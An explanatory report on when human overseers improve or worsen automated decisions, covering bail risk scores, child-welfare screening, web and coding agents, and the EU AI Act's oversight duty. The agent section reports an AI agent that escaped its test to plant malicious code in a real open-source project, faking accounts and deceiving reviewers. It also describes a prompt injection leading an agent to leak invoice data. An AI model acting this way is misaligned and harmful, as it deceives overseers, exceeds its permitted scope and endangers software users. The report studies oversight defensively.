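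A loss of 0.6 points is small, and the participants were students guessing test scores, not judges. Experts might do better, although Sele and Chugunova suspect that they would rely on the recommendations less, which would have lowered accuracy here. Errors that look plausible can also mislead people in tasks closer to those of a court. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system, and found that its wrong advice affected their judgements.

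### When a fact justifies an override

The results fit together once we ask what each group of people knew that the score did not:

| Who could override | What they knew that the score left out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most bail judges | Details of the charge, address, officer's warnings | Worse than the algorithm |
| About one bail judge in ten | The same | Better than the algorithm |
| Allegheny screeners | The phone call and the correct family records | Made up for many scores that were too low |
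| Colorado teams | The new allegation | Probably better than the algorithm alone |
| Participants in the experiment | Nothing | Slightly worse than the recommendation |

An override mostly adds noise when the person making it has no information beyond what the algorithm uses. Grimon and Mills note that their result agrees with a pooled analysis of studies of human and AI combinations, because their social workers had an advantage over the algorithm. But extra information is not enough to make overrides useful, since nearly all the bail judges had access to facts that could have helped them improve on the score, and most used them badly.

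Suppose a court thinks detention is justified only if the chance of misconduct is above 40 per cent, and the risk score puts a defendant's chance at 15 per cent. The defendant has no telephone number, which raises the chance to 18 per cent, still far too low to justify detention. A credible threat against a witness might raise it to 60 per cent, and then the judge should override the score. Missing telephone numbers are much more common than credible threats, so most overrides by a judge who detains for either reason will be mistakes.

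The Allegheny screeners had an easier task than the judges. A phone call describing an injured or abandoned child is strong evidence, and it comes from a different source from the score. The screeners were also correcting for a fault that had removed important facts from the calculation. Their success is good evidence that people can protect others when a system is broken, but it is weaker evidence that people should often overrule a system that works.

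An agency could therefore require anyone who overrides a score to record which fact the score left out, and then check which of these facts predict the outcome. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on the released defendants who got into trouble, and adding the most useful private information to the algorithm. This feedback would still leave out the people whom a judge wrongly detained. To learn about them, a court would have to release some defendants whom its judges would rather hold or, as the study did, use the decisions of more lenient judges.

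### Fairness and the right to a human decision

A concern for racial fairness does not explain why the less accurate judges did badly. Judges may accept some misconduct in return for treating racial groups more equally, so Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. About a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm, but the more accurate judges also tended to be the fairer ones.

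In Allegheny County, people did reduce the disparities that the score alone would have produced. Fogliato and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the program had chosen the same number of families by itself:

| Share of reports investigated | Involving a Black child | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the program | 68% | 59% |
| Screeners with the program | 62% | 53% |
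| Program alone (estimate) | 66% | 51% |

The screeners kept the gap at nine points, while the program alone would have widened it to 15. The smaller gap may not be fairer, because these figures do not show which children needed help. An unnecessary investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for a family, but failing to investigate may leave a child in danger.

In Colorado, teams without the risk score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children. Providing the score seems to have corrected this, as the difference largely disappeared when teams had it. The sample included only about 170 Black children, so the result needs repeating elsewhere before anyone relies on it.

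Some people would want a human to decide even if the decision were less accurate and no fairer. Sele and Chugunova cite Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. They also cite the Montréal Declaration, a widely signed statement of AI principles, under which a human should make the final decision, freely and with adequate information, wherever time and circumstances permit. Most of their participants liked algorithms, but when asked on a scale from 0 to 100 whether a human should always monitor important automated decisions, they answered 75 on average. The participants may not have realised that people can make such decisions worse, or they may have been willing to accept worse decisions.

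The bail study is compatible with a right to a human decision, but it raises the question of what that right should include. Judges in that city generally decided from the report before speaking to the defendant or a lawyer. The hearing took place by video, usually lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a question from the judge. Defendants in that court therefore get a human decision but have little chance to influence it. A longer hearing would show the defendant more respect and could give the judge better private information, though many judges would still need help to tell which parts of it matter.

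A right that exists to protect defendants gives someone whom the algorithm would detain a strong claim to have a person reconsider. It gives much less support to the about 3,800 harsh overrides, in which a judge detained someone whom the algorithm would have released. Those overrides have to be justified as protecting the public, and most of the judges were worse at that than the algorithm. A court could let judges release anyone but require a specific, recorded reason before they detain someone against the recommendation. None of these studies tested such a rule, and it would not help victims when a judge wrongly releases someone.

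## Agents that did better, or did less harm, because a person stepped in

Most of the bail judges made outcomes worse when they stepped in, but people have also stopped AI agents from doing serious harm. In July 2026, a student and a software developer kept an agent from planting malicious code in a publicly available program, though nobody had asked either of them to supervise it.

### A stranger's warning

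The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, was running the agent. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff had instructed seven models to break into simulated computer networks. They gave the agents open access to the internet, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations.

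AISI counted 19 of these actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 across nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer. It acted on the false premise that taking over the project would get it into the simulated network, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*.

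Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student with no connection to the test, noticed the malicious code and posted a warning. The agent replied from two accounts that he was mistaken, and he began to doubt himself. He then ran the code on an isolated system and examined it with help from Claude, an AI model from the same company as Mythos 5. The examination confirmed his suspicion, and the maintainer closed the request.

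AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm, but it warned that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". OODA Loop's *How a Texas student blew the whistle* reports that Demir found the sabotage attempt by chance, in a week he had meant to spend improving his CV. One chance discovery doesn't show how often other reviewers would catch a similar change.

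### Why these reviewers had a good chance

The proposed code could not affect the project until the maintainer accepted it. In the formula, waiting (w) and a false stop (C) would have done little harm, since at worst a useful improvement would have arrived late. A proposed change can wait for days without getting in anyone's way, unlike a robotaxi, which may block an ambulance while it waits for an answer. The harm from a wrong approval (H), however, could have reached everyone who installed the program.

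Demir was also looking at one suspicious change, while a developer supervising a coding agent may be answering the fiftieth prompt of the session. Demir had time to investigate and could test the code itself instead of judging a description of it.

That test mattered because the agent was trying to mislead its reviewers. In a Reuters story republished by Carrier Management (2026), Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, said the agent had moved from autonomous hacking to "interactive deception". Anyone who read only the discussion would have seen what looked like two users contradicting one. Running the code gave Demir evidence that did not depend on who argued more convincingly.

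AISI staff could have stopped the agent, but they did not know what it was doing because nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and a general security system detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff then shut down every run within an hour. Until then, catching the agent had been left to people who had never agreed to take part in the test.

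In response, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it also tightened limits on internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned tests. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of the work.

### Getting a web agent unstuck

The GitHub case has no comparison group, but researchers have run experiments comparing agents with and without a person's help. These experiments mostly measure whether the agent finished its task, so they provide little evidence about harm to bystanders.

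*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) tested a browser extension that lets a person and an agent share control of a website. The agent displays its next step for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the person objects. The person can also pause the agent, do some steps by hand and give control back. The human is therefore on the loop and can redirect the agent as well as stop it.

The study used 27 tasks, such as finding a particular forum post, and two language models, GPT-4o and the weaker, much smaller Llama 8B.

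| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Person's steps per task | Agent's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 5.5 |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 0 | 7.0 |
| Person with Llama 8B | 81% | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.9 | 0 |

With GPT-4o, people did only 15 per cent of the steps, yet the success rate almost doubled. They usually stepped in when the agent kept repeating a failed action or made an obvious mistake, such as opening the "Customers" page to look for an order. These errors are much easier to notice than the silent defects that developers missed in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

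The people in the experiment were three of the paper's authors, who knew the system far better than an ordinary user would. The pair beat a person working alone by fewer than two of the 27 tasks, so the difference could easily be chance. Counting steps also leaves out the effort of watching, since a person who took one step may still have had to check that six others were right.

The size of the gain is now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4o, released in 2024, failed more than half of these tasks, so a helper had many failures to correct. If an agent completes 95 per cent of its tasks by itself, a helper can add at most five percentage points. The agent's remaining errors are also likely to be less obvious than a wrong menu.

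### Help from someone who knows more

An agent can also ask for help when it gets stuck, so a person doesn't have to watch every step. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested this with a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, writes code and handles files. They found that help raised the agent's success rate on 162 research questions from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent, although the agent asked for it on only 10 per cent of them.

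The helper in that experiment was another language model simulating a user. It was GPT-4o, the same model as the agent, but it had a human-written plan for solving each question. In a second version, the helper was a more capable model without the plan, and the success rate rose to only 42.6 per cent. Taken at face value, this suggests that giving the helper more information was more useful than making it more capable. The child-welfare screeners also did well because they knew things that the risk score left out.

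But the plans often contained the answer. The researchers told the helper not to reveal it, but estimate that it did in 6 per cent of the tasks that the agent answered. In 18 per cent of tasks, the agent had no answer and the helper gave the final answer itself. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the helper having already seen the solution.

Mozannar and colleagues are too optimistic in calling their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback. Their reason is that a real person can step in at any time, but a real person can also be busy, misunderstand the question or reply carelessly, while the simulated user was always available.

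### Changing the plan

Twelve real people also tried Magentic-UI. Before starting a task, the system shows the user an editable list of planned steps. Participants often used this to add preferences that were not available to the agent. For instance, a user who knew that only the manufacturer sold the right laptop charger might change the shop in the plan. This may be one reason Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans they saw but very few individual commands.

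When the agent asked for approval during a task, four of the 12 participants wanted a third option besides accepting or rejecting the action. For example, if an agent proposes the right hotel for the wrong night, a reviewer who can correct the date doesn't have to choose between allowing a mistake and blocking useful work.

They also disagreed about how often the agent should ask. Half thought it didn't need approval to add an item to a shopping basket, but several wanted to be asked about payments. This fits the formula, since an item in a basket is easy to remove.

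Redirecting an agent works only if it understands the correction. Some participants changed the plan during a task, but found that the agent carried on much as before. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate benchmark, Collaborative Gym, in which communication errors occurred in 65 per cent of cases with real users. It also cites research in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent the right amount.

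A good plan can still lead to a wrong answer. In their first study, which appears to draw on the same 12 sessions, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted 16 wrong results in 31 attempts that people and the agent completed together. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six cases the agent could not find the children's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

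Nobody could have caught that error by reading the plan, because the agent made the guess later. Reviewing plans is a good way to correct what the agent is trying to do, but someone or something must still check what it did.

### Faster review that missed the same errors

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then looked for a better way to show people an agent's finished work. The existing display listed every step, with screenshots, and participants found it long and repetitive. In a second study, 12 people tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's process, a short text linking the agent's claims to evidence, and a specification listing the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

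People caught 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited a sensible website and did the right kind of calculation, but hide that it copied the wrong price. The specification also took the longest to use, at about nine minutes per answer. Each design had different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive.

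For a third study, the researchers combined the specification with links to the full record and compared it with the existing display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent, which is a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages make it possible to work out where those two came from:

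| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not improve the catch rate. The small gain in accuracy came from fewer false stops, and people who accepted wrong answers became more confident in them. The study had only 12 participants, so a larger one might find a real improvement, but companies that judge a review screen by how much its users like it could miss this rise in misplaced confidence.

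The green ticks beside each requirement may have been part of the problem. The researchers wrote them by hand but deliberately followed the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a tick. Participants could check for themselves in a browser, and many simply redid the task, which may also have made the two displays seem more alike. Few people would do that every day, because it removes most of the reason for using an agent.

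### Approving a consequence

A review screen can avoid repeating an agent's mistakes if separate software records what the agent does. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built such a screen for actions that look harmless on their own. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice details into a report. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send the report to the auditor.

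An ordinary prompt shows an approved recipient and an unremarkable file name. The new screen shows the user's original restriction and a notice that the attachment contains data from the full invoices, linked to the recorded steps behind that notice. The reviewer then decides whether sending the file would break the restriction.

The researchers divided 80 volunteers equally among four versions of the screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

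| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

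Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence seems to have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the plausible effect ranged from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. There was no gain when the violation depended on a chain of steps. In those cases, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through a series of files.

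The better screens also made people refuse more harmless requests and take about twice as long as they did with the short description. Whether these screens are worth using depends on what share of requests is harmful. The following estimates use the invented harm values from the first section and assume that the harm from waiting grows in proportion to reading time. If one request in ten is harmful, review with the short description reduces harm by about 3.9 units per action, and review with the consequence screen reduces it by about 6.5. If only one in a hundred is harmful, both add harm, and the consequence screen adds more (0.35 units against 0.16). People who see an unsafe request every other time stay suspicious, so the catch rate would probably fall too in practice, where such requests are rarer.

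The software behind the screen can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small AI models in situations designed to mislead them. Without the block, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs. With it, they did so in 6 and 7. The block also reduced the number of harmless runs each agent completed by four out of 120. The volunteers judged different cases, but these results suggest that a person doesn't need to make decisions the software can make using its records.

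The software still depends on people to state what they want. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's restriction, the software caught 38 per cent of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86 per cent. Yang and colleagues also found a need for explicit limits when they tested coding agents.

The software sometimes cannot determine whether an action is safe because the records are incomplete. Blocking every such action stops much legitimate work, so Hossain and colleagues propose sending these cases to a person with a statement of what is missing. They have not yet tested how well people would decide these cases, or whether a reviewer would notice if the software described a consequence wrongly.

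## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

In the experiment with approval screens, people caught more unsafe requests when the screen gave them the facts they needed. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require companies that sell certain AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but this duty does not apply yet. As written, it deals more directly with overseers who accept too much than with those who step in and make things worse.

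### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places most of its obligations on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Other systems are high-risk because they are safety components of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

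A company cannot escape these obligations by adding a person who approves the output. Arthur Cox, a law firm, explains that under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026), human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. The guidelines are not binding, however, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

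According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Nothing in the text limits this aim to the system's users, so risks to bystanders count too. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
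- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or ignore, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 does not generally require anyone to use these abilities on a particular decision, so a person on the loop may be enough to comply.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose a stadium uses such a system to spot banned fans, and each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five. If the checkers' errors are unrelated, both will confirm only one false match in 25. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph may both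 mistake the same lookalike for a banned fan, just as Anthropic's testers and its classifier tended to miss the same commands. The second check also makes it easier for banned fans to get in. If each checker wrongly rejects one correct match in ten, and their errors are unrelated, together they will reject about 19 per cent of correct matches.

EU or national law can waive the two-person check for police, border control, migration and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Police may have good reason to act quickly, for instance when they are looking for a kidnapped child. But the waiver also removes the second check where an error may do the most harm, because a false match could get an innocent person arrested or turned away at a border.

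### The seller's duties and the user's

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for its customers to carry out, or both. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers, the organisations that use the system, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers remain free to organise their own resources for this, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 26*.

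Suppose a bank buys a program that scores loan applications, and the provider supplies a clear screen and an override button. The bank receives 2,000 applications a day and hires two trained reviewers who each work seven hours, so they have about 25 seconds for each application. If the provider's instructions require a longer review, the bank is breaking them. If not, critics would have to argue that 25 seconds is too little "support", because neither article sets a minimum review time or number of staff.

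### When the duty applies

As of December 2026, Article 14 binds nobody. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone but postponed them:

| Type of system | When human oversight becomes compulsory |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices and some other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
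| AI in machinery | Equivalent rules under machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| AI in cars and aircraft | No fixed date; separate laws are to include similar requirements "in due course" |
| Systems already on sale when the rules start to apply | Only after a significant design change, or by 2 August 2030 if meant for public authorities |

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still working on the rest.

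Under the exemption for older systems, a company that sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. For example, a company could launch a hiring program in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years. It would also have a reason not to fix a poor review screen, because a significant redesign would bring the program under Article 14.

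Most systems in the earlier cases would fall outside Article 14 even if they operated in Europe. Robotaxis and aircraft come under separate laws, and the Act exempts purely military systems. A coding agent is not high-risk just because it can delete a database, although it might be if someone used it to screen job applicants. Article 14 would probably cover a risk score for bail judges.

### Whether people can do what the rules ask

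Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that officials remain free to override it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that all these policies assume people can oversee algorithms well, although the evidence suggests they cannot. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official sign each one. An official with discretion may accept an algorithm's bad advice or reject its good advice. Policies that demand meaningful involvement try to prevent this with training, explanations and warnings about over-reliance, as Article 14 does, but these do not reliably help people recognise a machine's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues add that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust.

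Green's larger worry is that officials who believe a nominal overseer will catch the errors may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected as inaccurate or unfair. When it harms somebody, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score at sentencing, provided the score did not determine the sentence. That condition is a safeguard only if judges use their discretion well, and most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues did not.

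Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval. Grimon and Mills's trial with Colorado child-welfare teams shows that such evidence can be collected. But the trial involved real decisions about children, so the county could not have obtained the same evidence without using the score. A limited trial with an agreed end date would be a reasonable compromise.

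If the evidence shows that an algorithm and its overseer work badly together, the agency must decide which to remove. Green is mainly concerned with faulty algorithms, which suggests removing the algorithm. In the bail study, however, the judges were less accurate than the score, so a court that dropped the score would leave decisions to the less accurate of the two.

### Jobs for a human besides catching errors

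Defenders of human decisions can reply that Green's evidence concerns only some of the reasons for involving a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish nine jobs that a human in the loop may have, and argue that lawmakers should know which ones they want the human to do. The examples here imagine an office that uses software to assess benefit claims.

| Role | What an official might do |
|---|---|
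| Corrective | Notice that the software has confused two claimants |
| Resilience | Switch to paper forms when the software fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for refusing a claim |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person and listen to them |
| Accountability | Answer for a wrongful refusal |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or serve as proof that the office has done something about the risk |
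| Friction | Slow down refusals so that someone can notice a pattern |
| Warm body | Keep a job that the software might have replaced |
| Interface | Help the claimant deal with the software |

Claimants may value being heard by an official even if the official decides no better than the software. Accountability is a weaker reason for human oversight if the official has no real power over the outcome, because the official then becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failures without being able to prevent them.

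The five abilities listed in Article 14 suit the corrective and resilience roles, but none involves hearing the person affected or giving them reasons. Other EU rules partly cover this. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and data protection law lets them contest some fully automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene.

Hearing appeals may also be a better use of officials' time than a quick look at every case. If one claimant in 50 appeals, officials can spend 50 times as long on each case, and the claimant can supply facts that the software never had. Such facts made overrides useful in child protection. But some people will not know that they can appeal, and an appeal comes too late to prevent immediate physical harm, such as a delivery robot knocking over a pedestrian.

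### Right answer, wrong method

An agent is harder to oversee than software that assesses claims, because the reviewer must judge a long series of actions as well as the result. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes this difficulty in a computational biology laboratory where a team tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on routine analyses.

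In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent's answer was within the permitted margin, so it would have passed a check of the output. But the researchers examined its method and found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

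Another task was to label when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher used a graph for a quick check, since the left and right legs should move in turn. The graph can reveal that the agent has used the wrong data, but it still looks plausible if every label is off by one video frame. An agent can shift the labels this way by carelessly moving data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one.

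Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages came to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing, control over what it may do, and a chance to intervene in time. Companies tend to provide pause buttons and approval prompts but neglect the information people need to decide when to use them. Article 14 goes further by requiring that overseers be able to understand and monitor the system. The abilities it lists do not include limiting in advance which files or tools an agent can access, although a provider could build in such limits.

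They recommend that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and show fewer but more relevant signals. Organisations that use agents should secure the right to inspect the vendor's records after an incident. These organisations should also decide who can halt an agent, revoke its access or order a rerun, and set aside time in those people's workload for it.

The fieldwork is good evidence that a correct answer can hide a bad method. It cannot show how often this happens, and the team was looking for faults, unlike most users. The team examined the agents' work after each run, so the fieldwork is weaker evidence about live monitoring. Passi and Singh did not test their recommendations. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried linking an agent's answers to the record of its work, but their reviewers accepted just as many wrong answers as before.

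### Losing the skill to oversee

Article 26 requires a competent overseer, but an overseer may lose that competence after being appointed. Mitchell and colleagues, whose August 2026 paper shares an author with *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. People who hand over a task have fewer chances to look for evidence, consider alternatives and practise the work. Beginners may be worse off than experts, because they may never learn the task well enough to recognise a mistake.

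Experienced developers also take shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, some treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automatic tests. Experts were especially likely to rely too much on an agent when they worked just outside their field, such as in an unfamiliar programming language.

However, a developer who skips a check may still be able to do it, so taking shortcuts does not necessarily mean losing skill. The best reason to expect skills to fade is still the older experience with industrial controllers that Bainbridge described. How quickly skills fade in people who oversee AI agents remains uncertain.

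Many of the paper's proposals are easy enough to try anyway. Overseers could regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotate between jobs and take enforced breaks. Employers could avoid appointing reviewers who benefit from approving the output, and drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. Reviewers could also record their own decision before seeing the machine's. This would work for a loan application, which a person can assess in minutes, but for an agent's long programming job it would mean doing much of the job twice.

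Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long people spend on each review. A reviewer may have stopped paying attention if that time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or if they spend no longer on harder cases. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure, for instance by leaving a request open while they do something else. Tests with planted errors are harder to cheat because the reviewer has to find the errors.

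The paper takes these ideas from other research and does not test them together. Users may also resist them, since there is some evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that better-behaved agents will make oversight unnecessary by arguing that nobody has yet demonstrated such agents, while the rules that rely on human overseers already exist.

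### Could Article 14 catch an overseer who adds harm?

A European court could have everything on Article 14's list in place, and its judges could still make worse decisions than if they had followed the risk score. If the court bought a score like the one in the bail study, the provider could explain the score's limits, warn about automation bias and build in an override button, and the court could appoint trained judges. Those judges might then override the score as badly as most of the American judges did.

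Article 14 mentions automation bias but not the opposite mistake, overriding a correct output. A court that counted only the errors its judges caught would miss these mistakes too. Suppose the system alone would make 10 harmful decisions in 1,000, and the judges stop four of them but cause six more by reversing correct decisions. The court would count four caught errors, although harmful decisions rose from 10 to 12.

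A regulator would have some grounds to object to human oversight that predictably increases risks. Article 14 of the Act requires that the system allow effective oversight and that the oversight aim to minimise risks, so such an arrangement arguably fails to comply. Article 9 also requires providers to identify foreseeable risks and test their systems against measures set in advance, and wrongful overrides are a foreseeable risk. But this argument relies on a broad reading of the text, because Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to compare outcomes with and without the overseer.

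The duty could even obstruct the remedy of giving software the final say, as aviation rules almost always do with the collision-avoidance system TCAS, because overseers must be able to override the system "in any particular situation". The words "appropriate and proportionate" leave some room for exceptions. A court could probably still make judges record a reason for each harsh override, because they would keep the power to override.

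The Act gives regulators a better argument against a company that uses an overseer to replace other safeguards. Under Article 14, oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and robustness. A company that had switched off automatic brakes, as Uber did, could not easily defend itself by pointing to the driver. The requirement that a stopped system be in a "safe state" might also help regulators act against harmful delays, since a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance is not safe for the patient. For cars, both arguments depend on whether lawmakers put similar wording into vehicle law.

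The missing standards could settle much of this, and so could the European Commission's planned further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. They could require providers to run trials with and without an overseer, measuring false stops and delays as well as caught errors. Deployers could then repeat the measurements with their own staff, under their normal workload, and often enough to notice if overseers' skills are fading.

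## What experiments and models say about when a human helps

To find out whether an overseer improves a system, a regulator would have to measure how well the person and the system each do alone and how well they do together. Few of the cases so far allowed all three measurements. Laboratory researchers have made them many times, mostly on small tasks where nobody can get hurt. Theorists have also worked out when a machine should leave a decision to a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

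### Working together or alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its answer first and a person made the final decision. The paper compared each human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone.

On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, that puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better one's performance alone. But people and AI together did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. A company that tests only whether AI helps its staff will therefore tend to find that it does, and may never learn that the AI would have done better without them.

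The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. One team of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, with the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People's final decisions added four mistakes per hundred to the AI's 27 in the hotel-review task and removed 17 in the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI. Across all the experiments, people and AI together did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Most of the bail judges, who were less accurate than the risk score,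 fit this pattern.

The type of task mattered too. The combination lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose from a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. In creative work, the person may supply an idea while the machine fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole job, and then the person picked an answer. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance, and those showed a small gain that could also be due to chance.

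The comparison with the better party is demanding, because the researchers learned which party was better only after the experiment. A hospital that has never measured its doctors and its software separately doesn't know which performs better. Part of the average loss may also be a statistical artefact, because chance tends to inflate the higher of the two scores.

A reviewer can also lower average accuracy while reducing total harm. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions a reviewer adds 20 mistakes that each do 10 units of harm, but prevents one that would have done 1,000. There are 19 more mistakes, but total harm falls by 800 units. The experiments rarely included a decision where a mistake would do so much more harm than the others.

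These results are dated, because the participants worked with AI from 2023 or earlier, most of it not generative. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, though only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone. Excluding eight unusual experiments reduces that gap to 0.20.

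Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas in the 2024 analysis they made no detectable difference. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses because they compared many features across very different experiments. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, the models it covers are older than those people now use.

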